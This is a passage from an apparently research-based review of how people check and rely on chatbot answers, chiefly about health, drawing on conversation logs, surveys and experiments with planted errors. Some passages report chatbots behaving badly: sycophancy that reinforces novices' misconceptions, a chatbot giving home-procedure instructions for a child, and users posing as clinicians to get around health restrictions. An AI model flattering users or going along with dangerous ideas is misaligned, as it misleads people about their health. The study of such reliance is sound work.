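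Users rarely disagree openly with chatbots in health conversations. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) draws on 11,000 English-language health conversations from WildChat and another public collection. Only 2% contained any disagreement or negative emotion from the user. More than half were a single question and answer, which gave the user no chance to object, but even if all such cases came from the longer conversations, the rate among those would be under 5%. The chatbots were older and probably made more mistakes than current ones, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that their answers were correct.

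Many users also put their own view into the question. Among messages asking for a treatment recommendation, about 23% asked whether a particular treatment would work rather than which was best. Two clinicians each reviewed 75 such messages for inappropriate treatments. One flagged 26 and the other 28, with only 18 in common. In one conversation, a user wanted to carry out a procedure on their child at home, and the chatbot gave instructions even though it also said that only professionals should do it. If a chatbot goes along with a bad idea like this, the exchange gives the user no reason to check the belief they started with.

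### What the records leave out

No published study of real conversations seems to measure both how easily users could check the answers and how far they relied on them. Biswas and Lin probably come closest, since they record how users responded across different topics. But their topics, taken from an earlier study of ChatGPT use, describe only what a request is about and don't identify who is asking.

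Missing information about checks outside the chat could even reverse a comparison between kinds of answers. Suppose people check 80% of the code they get, always by running it, and 20% of the legal answers, half the time by asking the chatbot whether it is sure and half the time by calling an advice line. If the code always runs, the records will show checks on none of the code and on 10% of the legal answers. Anyone relying on those records would conclude that people check legal answers more often than code, when they check them a quarter as often.

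A user's knowledge is easier to estimate, at least roughly. Anthropic estimated users' expertise from records of Claude Code, its programming tool. Experts in the subject of the work succeeded more often than others and recovered from errors more easily, though their lead over people with intermediate knowledge was modest. Researchers could try something similar with health questions, since pharmacists and lay users tend to word them differently. However, Paruchuri and colleagues note that some users pose as clinicians to get around a chatbot's restrictions on health advice. Researchers would have to allow for this, because a classifier would presumably mislabel some of these users as clinicians.

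In most of these studies, a language model read the conversations and the researchers saw mainly its labels, so the findings also depend on how accurate those labels were. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model will give an answer for every conversation if the question demands one. Asked about users' attitudes to running, it might label someone who wanted book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is sedentary. A model asked what went wrong in each conversation will find a fault in all of them unless it is allowed to answer "nothing". Shao and colleagues tested each of their questions on ten public conversations and adjusted the wording until the model's labels matched their own on all ten, but many labels on the other 249,834 could still be wrong.

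The companies also decide what to release. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who says of company usage reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate" them. The Stanford study partly addresses this objection, because Anthropic let the team choose its own questions and publish whatever it found. But the team saw only totals and summaries, all from one company's users.

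The largest gap in these records is what people did after the chat. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead, and proposes interviewing people some time after they received guidance. These interviews would be most informative if interviewers also asked what the person had decided before the chat.

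## What people say about when they ask and when they check

Researchers can fill some of the gaps in conversation records by surveying or interviewing people about why they asked a chatbot and what they did with the answer.

Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults in June and asked those who used chatbots about eight health-related reasons for doing so. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of all adults used chatbots for at least one of these reasons.

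| Reason for using a chatbot | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| To get health information quickly | 28% |
| To work out what is causing symptoms | 25% |
| To get health information at little or no cost | 22% |
| To get information about treatments | 22% |
| To learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% |
| To understand lab results | 20% |
| To ask about something they are uncomfortable discussing | 18% |
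| To help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% |

*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. So roughly two-thirds of chatbot users ask about health at some point. In the Copilot and WildChat records, though, only 5–8% of conversations were about health. Apparently many people ask about health occasionally, but few ask often. The claim about share therefore looks much stronger if one counts people instead of conversations.

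Answers are easier to check when people ask for some of these reasons than for others. Someone reading up on a doctor's diagnosis can compare the answer with a professional opinion, and may have a follow-up appointment where they can raise any conflict. Someone deciding whether to see a doctor may have neither, and a wrong answer that they don't need to go keeps them away from the person most likely to notice the error.

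Of the 34% of adults who use chatbots for health, low cost matters to about two-thirds, or 22% of all adults. Use rises with income, from 28% of lower-income adults to 33% of middle-income and 48% of upper-income adults. This doesn't show that cost is unimportant, because richer people are also more likely to use chatbots in general.

According to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, 40% of uninsured adults had used AI for health information in the past year, compared with 32% of all adults. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports on a survey by West Health and Gallup from late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said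 they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they were unable to.

People without access to a doctor may otherwise have to guess, so relying on a chatbot could be reasonable even if it makes mistakes. But they also lack the best way to check its answers, which is to ask a doctor. Most users are not in this position, and more than half of the respondents in the Gallup survey said they used AI to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor.

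### Helpful but not highly accurate

In Pew's June survey, 47% of people who use chatbots for health information called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and 5% called it not too or not at all helpful.

In an October 2025 Pew survey, only 18% of people who got health information from chatbots rated it extremely or very accurate, although nearly half found chatbots very convenient, according to Healthcare Dive. The corresponding accuracy figures were 65% for healthcare providers and 7% for social media, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*.

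The two surveys were eight months apart and defined users differently, so the gap between 47% and 18% is only approximate. Still, it counts against the idea that people use chatbots for health because they think the answers are nearly always right.

But users can judge helpfulness much more easily than accuracy. A person knows whether an explanation of their lab results made sense to them, but may have no idea whether it was correct. The 18% therefore measures people's impressions, and some of those who chose a middling rating may not have known how accurate the answers were. The figure also doesn't show what people did next.

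### How many people say they check

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people in May 2024 through a website that pays research participants. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information in the past year, 12 (19%) said they had cross-checked it, compared with 144 (49%) of the 291 who had used search engines. With so few chatbot users, the true share for chatbots could be anywhere from about 11% to 30%, but even 30% would be well below the share for search engines.

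Yun and Bickmore describe the chatbot users as more cautious, because only 30 of the 63 followed the advice, compared with 184 of the 291 search engine users. The chatbot users may well have been cautious in not following the advice, but not in leaving it unchecked. Since 30 followed it and only 12 checked it, at least 18 of the 63 (29%) followed it without reporting a check. The same subtraction gives at least 40 of the 291 search engine users (14%). Both figures are minimums, so the real difference could be larger, smaller or reversed.

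About half of the search engine users had looked up medications, compared with about a quarter of the chatbot users, so the chatbot answers may have needed less checking. A search also returns several sources at once, so comparing them is almost part of searching.

How people checked is perhaps more worrying than how often they did. People most often checked information from search engines by asking a health professional, but none of the sixteen people who described how they checked chatbot answers mentioned asking one. They mostly used Google or medical websites, which help only if readers can tell whether the page applies to their case.

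Yun and Bickmore also asked people to rate their own skill at finding and judging health information online. People who rated themselves higher cross-checked slightly more, across all sources (a correlation of .12). This fits the claim that people check less when they are less able to judge, but the link is very weak, and the ratings measure confidence as much as skill.

Other surveys suggest that people check answers much more often. In Pyae's survey, 67% of the 153 respondents agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and about one in ten disagreed. When asked what they always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers, 48% work-related output and 37% creative ideas. Three-quarters of respondents studied or worked in computing or engineering, and two-thirds used chatbots every day. The errors that most often made them doubt an answer were mistakes in mathematics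 and invented references. An engineering student can catch both fairly easily, so these reports show that people notice errors when they have the means to, but not how many they miss elsewhere.

Ryser and colleagues asked people in Germany, Switzerland and Austria about their use of ChatGPT in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 187 who used such tools, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. If that 66% includes anyone who sometimes skips the check, the comparable figure from Ryser and colleagues is 62%, which combines those who check selectively with those who never check.

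### What prompts people to check

The respondent in Ryser and colleagues' study who checked more when less able to judge an answer would also never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions about subjects they knew nothing about. They relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. This person was aware of the limits of their knowledge and adjusted both their checking and their reliance accordingly. If most people behaved this way, the adoption claim and the checking claim would both be false.

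Among others in the same study, one person said they checked answers only if they seemed wrong or unclear, and another followed a gut instinct when an answer seemed strange. Few explained why they did not check at all, but the reasons given included thinking that ChatGPT was "reputable". Ryser and colleagues attributed most of the failure to check to a lack of expertise and subject knowledge. That interpretation rests on a handful of comments, not on a comparison of people with more and less knowledge.

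The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, found a similar split when it interviewed people in the US and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. *Where Information Comes From* reports that interviewees checked an answer when the stakes were high or when it conflicted with what they already believed. People looking into legal procedures, for example, compared the chatbot's answer with government or law firm websites. One American said they relied fully on chatbots only for things they didn't care that much about.

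Checking only the answers that conflict with one's beliefs works well for people whose beliefs are mostly right. Suppose someone checks a chatbot's yes-or-no answers only when they disagree. If they would answer 90% of the questions correctly on their own, they will check 90% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If they would answer only 30% correctly, perhaps because the subject is full of popular misconceptions, they will check 30% of the wrong answers and 70% of the right ones.

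An answer can't conflict with a user's beliefs if the user has none on the subject. A lay user who has never thought about ramipril and potassium will find "no problem" and "don't combine them" equally easy to accept, so a conflict with prior belief will never prompt them to check, however often the chatbot is wrong. Some of CNTI's interviewees noticed outdated information, such as last year's football fixtures, because they were already well informed on the topic.

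Of the two reasons, only high stakes could lead such a person to check, and recognising the stakes can also take knowledge. Potassium tablets, for example, are easy to mistake for a harmless supplement. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) quotes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and doesn't necessarily have time to see a doctor about "something that I feel is minor". She may usually be right about what is minor, but a person with no medical training can misjudge that as well as the cause.

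People can form a belief before they ask a chatbot. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* cites a survey in which 62% of US adults who used chatbots for health typically went to a search engine first. The search may give them an idea of what the answer should be, and so a chance to notice if the chatbot's answer conflicts with it, even if the idea came from a poor website.

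Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. The workers gave 936 examples of tasks in which they had used AI. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more when they were more confident in their own. The finding about self-confidence fits the claim that people check more when they are better able to judge the result, provided that people who feel able to do a task are also better judges of the result. But their confidence may be misplaced, and critical thinking in this study covered more than checking.

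The link with confidence in the AI seems to conflict with Pyae's finding that trust had almost no relation to checking. This may be because Pyae asked about trust in chatbots generally, whereas Lee and colleagues asked about particular tasks. A person with moderate trust in chatbots overall can accept a summary without checking it but check a calculation line by line, and a general question about trust would miss that difference.

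### When the chatbot chooses the sources

Many chatbots now link to web pages, which should make their answers easier to check, but CNTI's interviewees tended to treat the links as a guarantee of accuracy. They opened the list of sources or hovered over the links to see which sites were cited, but few read the pages every time. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

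In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), of the Technion in Israel, watched 30 adults check answers. They asked participants to advise a friend considering buying an expensive juice-based detox kit, then to research a second question of their choice, such as whether children should take Ritalin. Participants gave their advice before searching, then searched with both Google and Microsoft's Bing Chat, in varying order.

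On Google, every participant consulted at least three sources, and 23 went to official ones such as health ministries, healthcare providers or academic articles, even when these weren't the top results. With Bing Chat, half the participants clicked on the sources it listed, mainly to see whether it had summarised the pages correctly. That check doesn't show whether other reliable sources agree, so an accurate summary of a page by someone who sells detox kits would pass it.

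Twelve participants judged Bing Chat by the kinds of sites it cited, without investigating the sites themselves. Some were critical, and one complained that it had cited news sites when they wanted scientific sources. Twelve said they believed a machine is more objective or trustworthy than people. None asked the chatbot why it had chosen its sources or whether scientists agreed, although the researchers had shown them how to ask such questions at an earlier session.

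The change matters most to people who can't judge the content. They can still check whether sources agree, but agreement is evidence only if the sources are reasonably independent, as Goldman argued about experts. Participants using Google chose which pages to open, while Bing Chat both wrote the answer and chose the pages that supported it. CNTI's interviewees faced the same problem when they compared the answers of two chatbots, which was their most common method of checking.

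The same 16 participants looked for support for their existing beliefs on both Google and Bing Chat. One who opposed disposable tableware searched Google for "bamboo utensils disadvantages" and then asked Bing Chat much the same question. Although prior beliefs can help people notice errors, they can also lead people to look only for evidence that they were right.

The observations date from the summer of 2023, when most participants had little experience with AI, and today's users may have developed better habits. Google now often puts an AI-written summary above its search results. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues cite a 2025 study of browsing data which found that people were less likely to click on links when a summary appeared. A user who leaves a chatbot to check its answer on Google may therefore read another AI-written answer instead.

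### Researchers outside their own subject

Academic researchers should be better at checking chatbot answers, since checking sources is part of their job. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 of them, from doctoral students to postdoctoral researchers, using chatbots for tasks they had already planned. The participants talked through what they were doing and didn't know until afterwards that the study was about checking.

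They used methods that few of the Technion participants tried. They searched Google Scholar to make sure references existed, looked up authors' publications and affiliations, and opened papers to find the sentence a claim was based on. Several knew from experience that chatbots invent references, and one received invented references during the session.

These skills didn't replace knowledge of the subject. Researchers who knew a topic well noticed small discrepancies and followed them up, whereas those new to a topic "often did not verify at all". Researchers checked selected points in summaries of papers they knew, but often accepted summaries of papers they hadn't read. One participant came across an evaluation method they had never heard of, guessed that it was useful and moved on. Another admitted accepting information on unfamiliar subjects if it sounded plausible.

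This is probably the most direct support for the checking claim in these interviews and observations, because the people involved habitually check and have the tools to do it. But four of the 16 insisted that checking was essential however much they knew about a topic, and two said that unfamiliar topics called for more care. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also didn't count how often each person checked familiar and unfamiliar material, so "often" could mean a few memorable cases.

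People who were familiar with a subject didn't always check what the chatbot said about it. One participant noticed that a summary had named the wrong version of a model but let it pass because the difference didn't matter for the task. The same person looked further when unsure where a dataset had come from, which was central to what they wanted to know. Six participants put off checking until they were ready to use the information in a paper, thesis or other work. This saves effort, since much of what people read never gets used. It is riskier for someone learning a new subject, who may have forgotten by then which ideas came from the chatbot and still needed checking.

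### Saying and doing

Pew has the best sample of any of these surveys. It recruits its panel from randomly selected home addresses and weights the answers to match the adult population. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 86% of the panel members invited to the June survey took part, but the response rate is 3% when it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. The margin of error of 1.8 percentage points doesn't account for any differences between those who stayed and everyone else.

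The evidence on checking comes from narrower groups. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and Pyae recruited through online communities interested in technology. These people can probably check an answer more easily than most, and may be more aware that they should. The rates of checking they report could easily be higher than the general public's.

People can also report only the errors they noticed and remember. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot, but few could describe a specific case. In Ryser and colleagues' study, 18% said they had never come across a hallucination (a false but plausible statement by a chatbot) and 14% weren't sure. Some of these people may not have seen any, and others may have believed every one they saw. No survey can separate the two groups by asking them. Even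 watching people has limits, because a participant who accepts an answer without thinking about it has no decision to describe, as Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out.

Taking part in a study can also change people's answers. Two of Ryser and colleagues' respondents seem to have lost trust in ChatGPT after the survey showed them an example of a hallucination. One said that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

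People also describe better habits than they practise. In the Technion study, 26 of the 30 participants said that an author's expertise mattered when judging a web page. While searching Google, only four paid attention to who the author was, and one of those four looked for more information about them. A researcher was watching, and Dabran-Zivan and colleagues think this made participants try harder than they would at home.

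Survey designers could avoid some of this by asking about the last chatbot answer a person acted on instead of their habits. They could ask what the answer was about, how well the person could have judged it without help, and what they did before acting on it. Lee and colleagues came close to this by collecting specific examples from work. A similar survey about health, law and money could compare answers people felt able to judge with those they didn't, although respondents still couldn't report errors they never noticed.

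## Experiments on accepting, checking and acting on answers

Researchers can also measure overreliance directly, by planting errors in a chatbot's answers and counting how many people adopt them.

### Accepting planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people say 10p, which would make the bat £1.10 and the total £1.20.

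In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, while 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Participants opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

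The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many would have given the tempting answer anyway. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 31.5% of those for which it had a wrong answer ready, a fall of about 14 percentage points. The 31.5% includes puzzles for which they never opened the chat. If the whole fall came from the 52.8% of puzzles for which they did, the chatbot's wrong answers lowered the share solved among those puzzles by about 27 percentage points. That is a large effect, but only about a third of 79.8%.

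These wrong answers were also easy to check, since adding up two prices takes a few seconds. People may therefore accept many wrong answers even when checking takes almost no effort. If another study found that lay users accept 80% of wrong answers about drug interactions, that alone wouldn't support the adoption claim. The study would also have to compare those answers with ones that the same people could judge.

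Participants with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those without it (77% versus 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not clearly fall as the number of wrong answers rose.

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave found no clear sign that time pressure made people accept more answers unchecked, although in theory it should, because checking takes up more of the time available. They gave about half the participants 30 seconds per puzzle. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without.

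In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each right answer and were told after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they hadn't just become warier. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback. A lay user asking about medicines usually has a reason to care about the answer but gets no such feedback.

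In everyday work, errors are often mixed in with many correct statements. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues asked 77 people recruited at two universities to do three tasks using a chatbot based on GPT-4, a model from 2023. They chose tasks that each called for a different way of checking the answers.

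| Task | Planted errors | Main way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking, with false reasons | General knowledge |
| Summarise a 700-word scientific article | 11 altered facts | Reading the article |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Searching the web |

The study compared people who left many errors in their work with people who left few, and did not estimate an average acceptance rate. In the trip-planning task, those who left many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who left few did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the article and trip tasks, people who read carefully at the start tended to leave fewer errors. These are only correlations, and the 15-minute limit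 on each task may have pushed some people into copying. The scoring also can't distinguish participants who left out a false detail because they noticed it was false from those who left it out to save space.

Nine participants in the ranking task seemed to have doubts and raised them with the chatbot, but ended up relying on it heavily. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another said that the chatbot had explained away their disagreement and convinced them. These participants knew enough to suspect an error, but they checked with the system that had made it. This check was unusually weak in the experiment because the chatbot had instructions to defend its ranking with convincing but false reasons, whereas an ordinary chatbot might have changed its answer.

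### Who checks

Yazan and colleagues let participants check a chatbot's answers in any way they liked. Each of the six questions came with four possible answers, the chatbot's answer already displayed, and a button for searching the web. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and linked to its sources.

Whether people checked depended far more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for every question and 63 never opened one. Only the other 54 checked some answers this way and not others, so only they could fit the checking claim, in which people check the answers they can judge and accept the rest. But most participants found the topics of all six questions unfamiliar, with average ratings between 1.7 and 2.3 on a seven-point scale. A mixture of familiar and unfamiliar topics might have produced more variation.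 People who felt less familiar with a topic were slightly more likely to check, though this could be chance.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other pages and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. Pyae's survey found almost no such relation. The results may differ because Yazan and colleagues measured trust at the end of the experiment. They treat it as an attitude participants brought with them, but some participants may have trusted chatbots less because they had just checked an answer and found it wrong.

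The same problem affects their results on difficulty. After each question, participants rated how hard they thought it was for the chatbot. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 50% higher odds of opening an ordinary web page and about 84% lower odds of agreeing with the chatbot. People may have grown suspicious because the question looked hard, or rated it hard because they had found conflicting information. Higher ratings were associated with rejecting right answers as well as wrong ones, and with slightly lower accuracy overall.

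The evidence on tone is stronger, because Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm version, which used emojis and began each answer with "Amazing question!", roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but fell just short of statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot tells them. Warmth had no clear effect on whether participants checked the answers or on how many questions they got right.

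Opening more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate. This is less surprising because the researchers wrote most of the questions themselves, on topics where sources conflict. For example, one question was which South American country is second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The right answer was Colombia and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. A Wikipedia entry also puts Venezuela ahead of Colombia, so a participant who checked there would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

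People who tended to consult other AI tools got more questions right. But they did no better on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so their advantage may come from the kind of people they are rather than from using the tools. The participants were also an unusual group, since most people who started the survey quit when they learned that they had to install a browser extension that tracked them. Those who stayed may check answers more than the general public does, or may at least mind being tracked less.

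### Does knowing less raise reliance?

Researchers often say that novices accept too much AI advice and experts too little. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier work in which experienced radiologists tended to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were easier to mislead.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning that it credited something specific the student had done, preferably their effort. GPT-4's verdicts were right 80% of the time. The figures below for people with AI advice are averages over the four ways the experiment presented that advice.

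| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Error rate on cases the AI misjudged, without its advice | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Error rate on cases the AI misjudged, with its advice | 69.6% | 79.6% |

Wrong advice raised the error rate by 26 percentage points among non-tutors and 18 points among tutors. The non-tutors were easier to mislead, as the adoption claim predicts. But without AI, the tutors were no better at the task than the non-tutors, perhaps because everyone had read the same short guidelines first, so superior knowledge probably doesn't explain the tutors' resistance. They may just have been more confident in their own judgement, which would also explain why they overrode good advice. The groups differed in other ways too, including an average age of 22 for the tutors and 39 for the non-tutors.

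Familiarity with a subject can make a person easier to mislead. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a familiarity rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 50% higher odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. One question asked which single man-eating animal had caused the most deaths. The chatbot wrongly answered that it was a mosquito. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which killed people in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century. Many people have heard that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal, so a vague memory would have made the error look right. Familiarity with the technology seemed more useful. People who knew terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong, but they were no more likely to check its answers.

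A chatbot can also reinforce novices' mistaken beliefs. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025), each novice worked on complex problems with two chatbots. One was highly sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users at the expense of accuracy, while the other corrected their misconceptions. Unhelpful overreliance occurred in 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% of those with the other. Yet 71% of participants did not notice the sycophancy. Since all of them were novices, the experiment can't show whether experts would have noticed it more often.

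None of these studies changed how easily people could find out whether an answer was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came closer by varying whether participants learned the right answer afterwards. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. Some had an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. A final question then tested how far they relied on the AI. The table shows how often the AI persuaded participants.

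| | Told the right answers | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a record of being right | 67% | 38% |
| AI with a record of being wrong | 21% | 48% |

People who were told the right answers came to rely on the good advisor much more than the bad one, while those who weren't told found the two about equally persuasive. Overall willingness to accept advice hardly differed, averaging 44% for those told the answers and 43% for those not told. These averages are rough because the figures come from several experiments, but they suggest that being unable to check answers kept people from favouring the better advisor without making them more deferential overall.

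Prior knowledge seems to matter in a similar way. Advisors were more successful arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. A lay user who has never thought about ramipril and potassium is like the less confident participants. They may be no more willing than a pharmacist to believe a chatbot, but they have much less knowledge to stop them from believing it when it is wrong.

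In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, in which participants did learn the right answers, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. The human advisors were other participants, so the result suggests that people may give a chatbot's advice more weight than that of a friend with no relevant training, but it doesn't show that they prefer a chatbot's advice to a professional's.

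### Acting on medical answers

A person taking a quiz can adopt an answer with a single click, but someone who feels ill has to describe the problem to the chatbot, choose among its suggestions and decide what to do.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested these steps with 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a persistent headache, as if they were the patient. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three groups each used one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 (from Meta) or Command R+ (from Cohere), all released in 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website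 such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

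Part of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

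The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, depending on the model. So in at least three conversations in ten, a model mentioned a relevant condition that the user left out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Users named an average of 1.3 conditions, 39% of them correct, which is only slightly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions. Most users apparently couldn't tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. They rejected some right answers and adopted some wrong ones, so deferring more to the models might have helped some of them.

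A few participants found ways to test the advice without medical training. One held back a piece of information and used it later to see whether the model's suggestions still made sense. Others steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes.

The models are now two years old, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms or saying which suggestion is most likely. Higher exam scores wouldn't show this, because Bean and colleagues found that scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. How hard a scenario was for these simulated patients was unrelated to how hard it was for real people. Testing only with simulated patients would have led a developer to greatly overestimate how well real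 people would do.

### Following personal advice

The participants in the Oxford trial weren't ill and didn't have to live with their decisions. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied advice about people's own lives in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults and had most of them spend 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. A control group talked to the model about hobbies or interests.

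Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal topic said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had mostly received suggestions about their hobbies. The difference of 16 percentage points shows that people are at least as ready to act on advice about personal problems as on advice about hobbies. The 75.6% figure may overstate the chatbot's influence, because people tend to ask for advice they are already inclined to take and may exaggerate how much of it they followed.

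The trial found no clear link between how much was at stake and whether people followed the chatbot's advice. A language model rated each piece of advice by how serious its consequences could be, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. People followed more than 60% of the advice in the highest categories. However, the trial recorded only whether people acted on the advice, so someone who asked a doctor about it first would count the same as someone who followed it at once.

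It is also unclear how much of this advice people needed to check. Luettgau and colleagues describe the advice as almost certainly non-technical, and a separate model screened out replies that looked harmful before participants saw them. A later review found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. The 75.6% figure therefore measures reliance rather than overreliance.

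Participants were more likely to act on advice they found surprising, whereas people in the interview studies said they tended to check answers that conflicted with their beliefs. These findings are compatible if "surprising" mostly meant a new idea, such as a different way to raise a problem with a partner. In a randomised comparison, giving the model information about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but a commercial chatbot with access to months of conversations may have far more information about its users.

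The advice brought no lasting benefit to well-being compared with talking about hobbies. People who said they had followed it reported greater improvements than those who hadn't, but the same was true in the control group. Motivated people may be more likely to follow suggestions and to feel better a few weeks later. Rates of worsening anxiety and depression were similar in all groups, at about 6–8%.

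### What people would otherwise have done

Adopting a wrong answer leaves people worse off only if they would have done better without the chatbot. Even the results of experiments with many planted errors look different when compared with how well people do without one.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Since each happened about half the time, they solved around 51% overall, compared with 46% for people working alone. A chatbot that was wrong about half the time still helped slightly. If a is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right, and people respond to it in the same way whatever that share is, having it improves their results whenever

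a × 71.0 + (1 − a) × 31.5 > 45.8

This is true for any a above about 0.36. The threshold is low because the puzzles are designed to mislead, so people do badly on their own. It would be higher for people who know the subject well, and where a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, such as when someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot also raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. People with the chatbot were 77% confident and 51% right, compared with 65% and 46% for people working alone. Outside the laboratory, that extra confidence could stop someone from seeking a second opinion that would have caught an error.

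In the tutoring experiment, anyone who followed every AI verdict would have been right 80% of the time. The non-tutors were right 75.5% of the time and the tutors 71.6%, so both groups lost accuracy by overriding the AI. They might reasonably have wanted to keep their own judgement, though, since nobody had told them how accurate the AI was.

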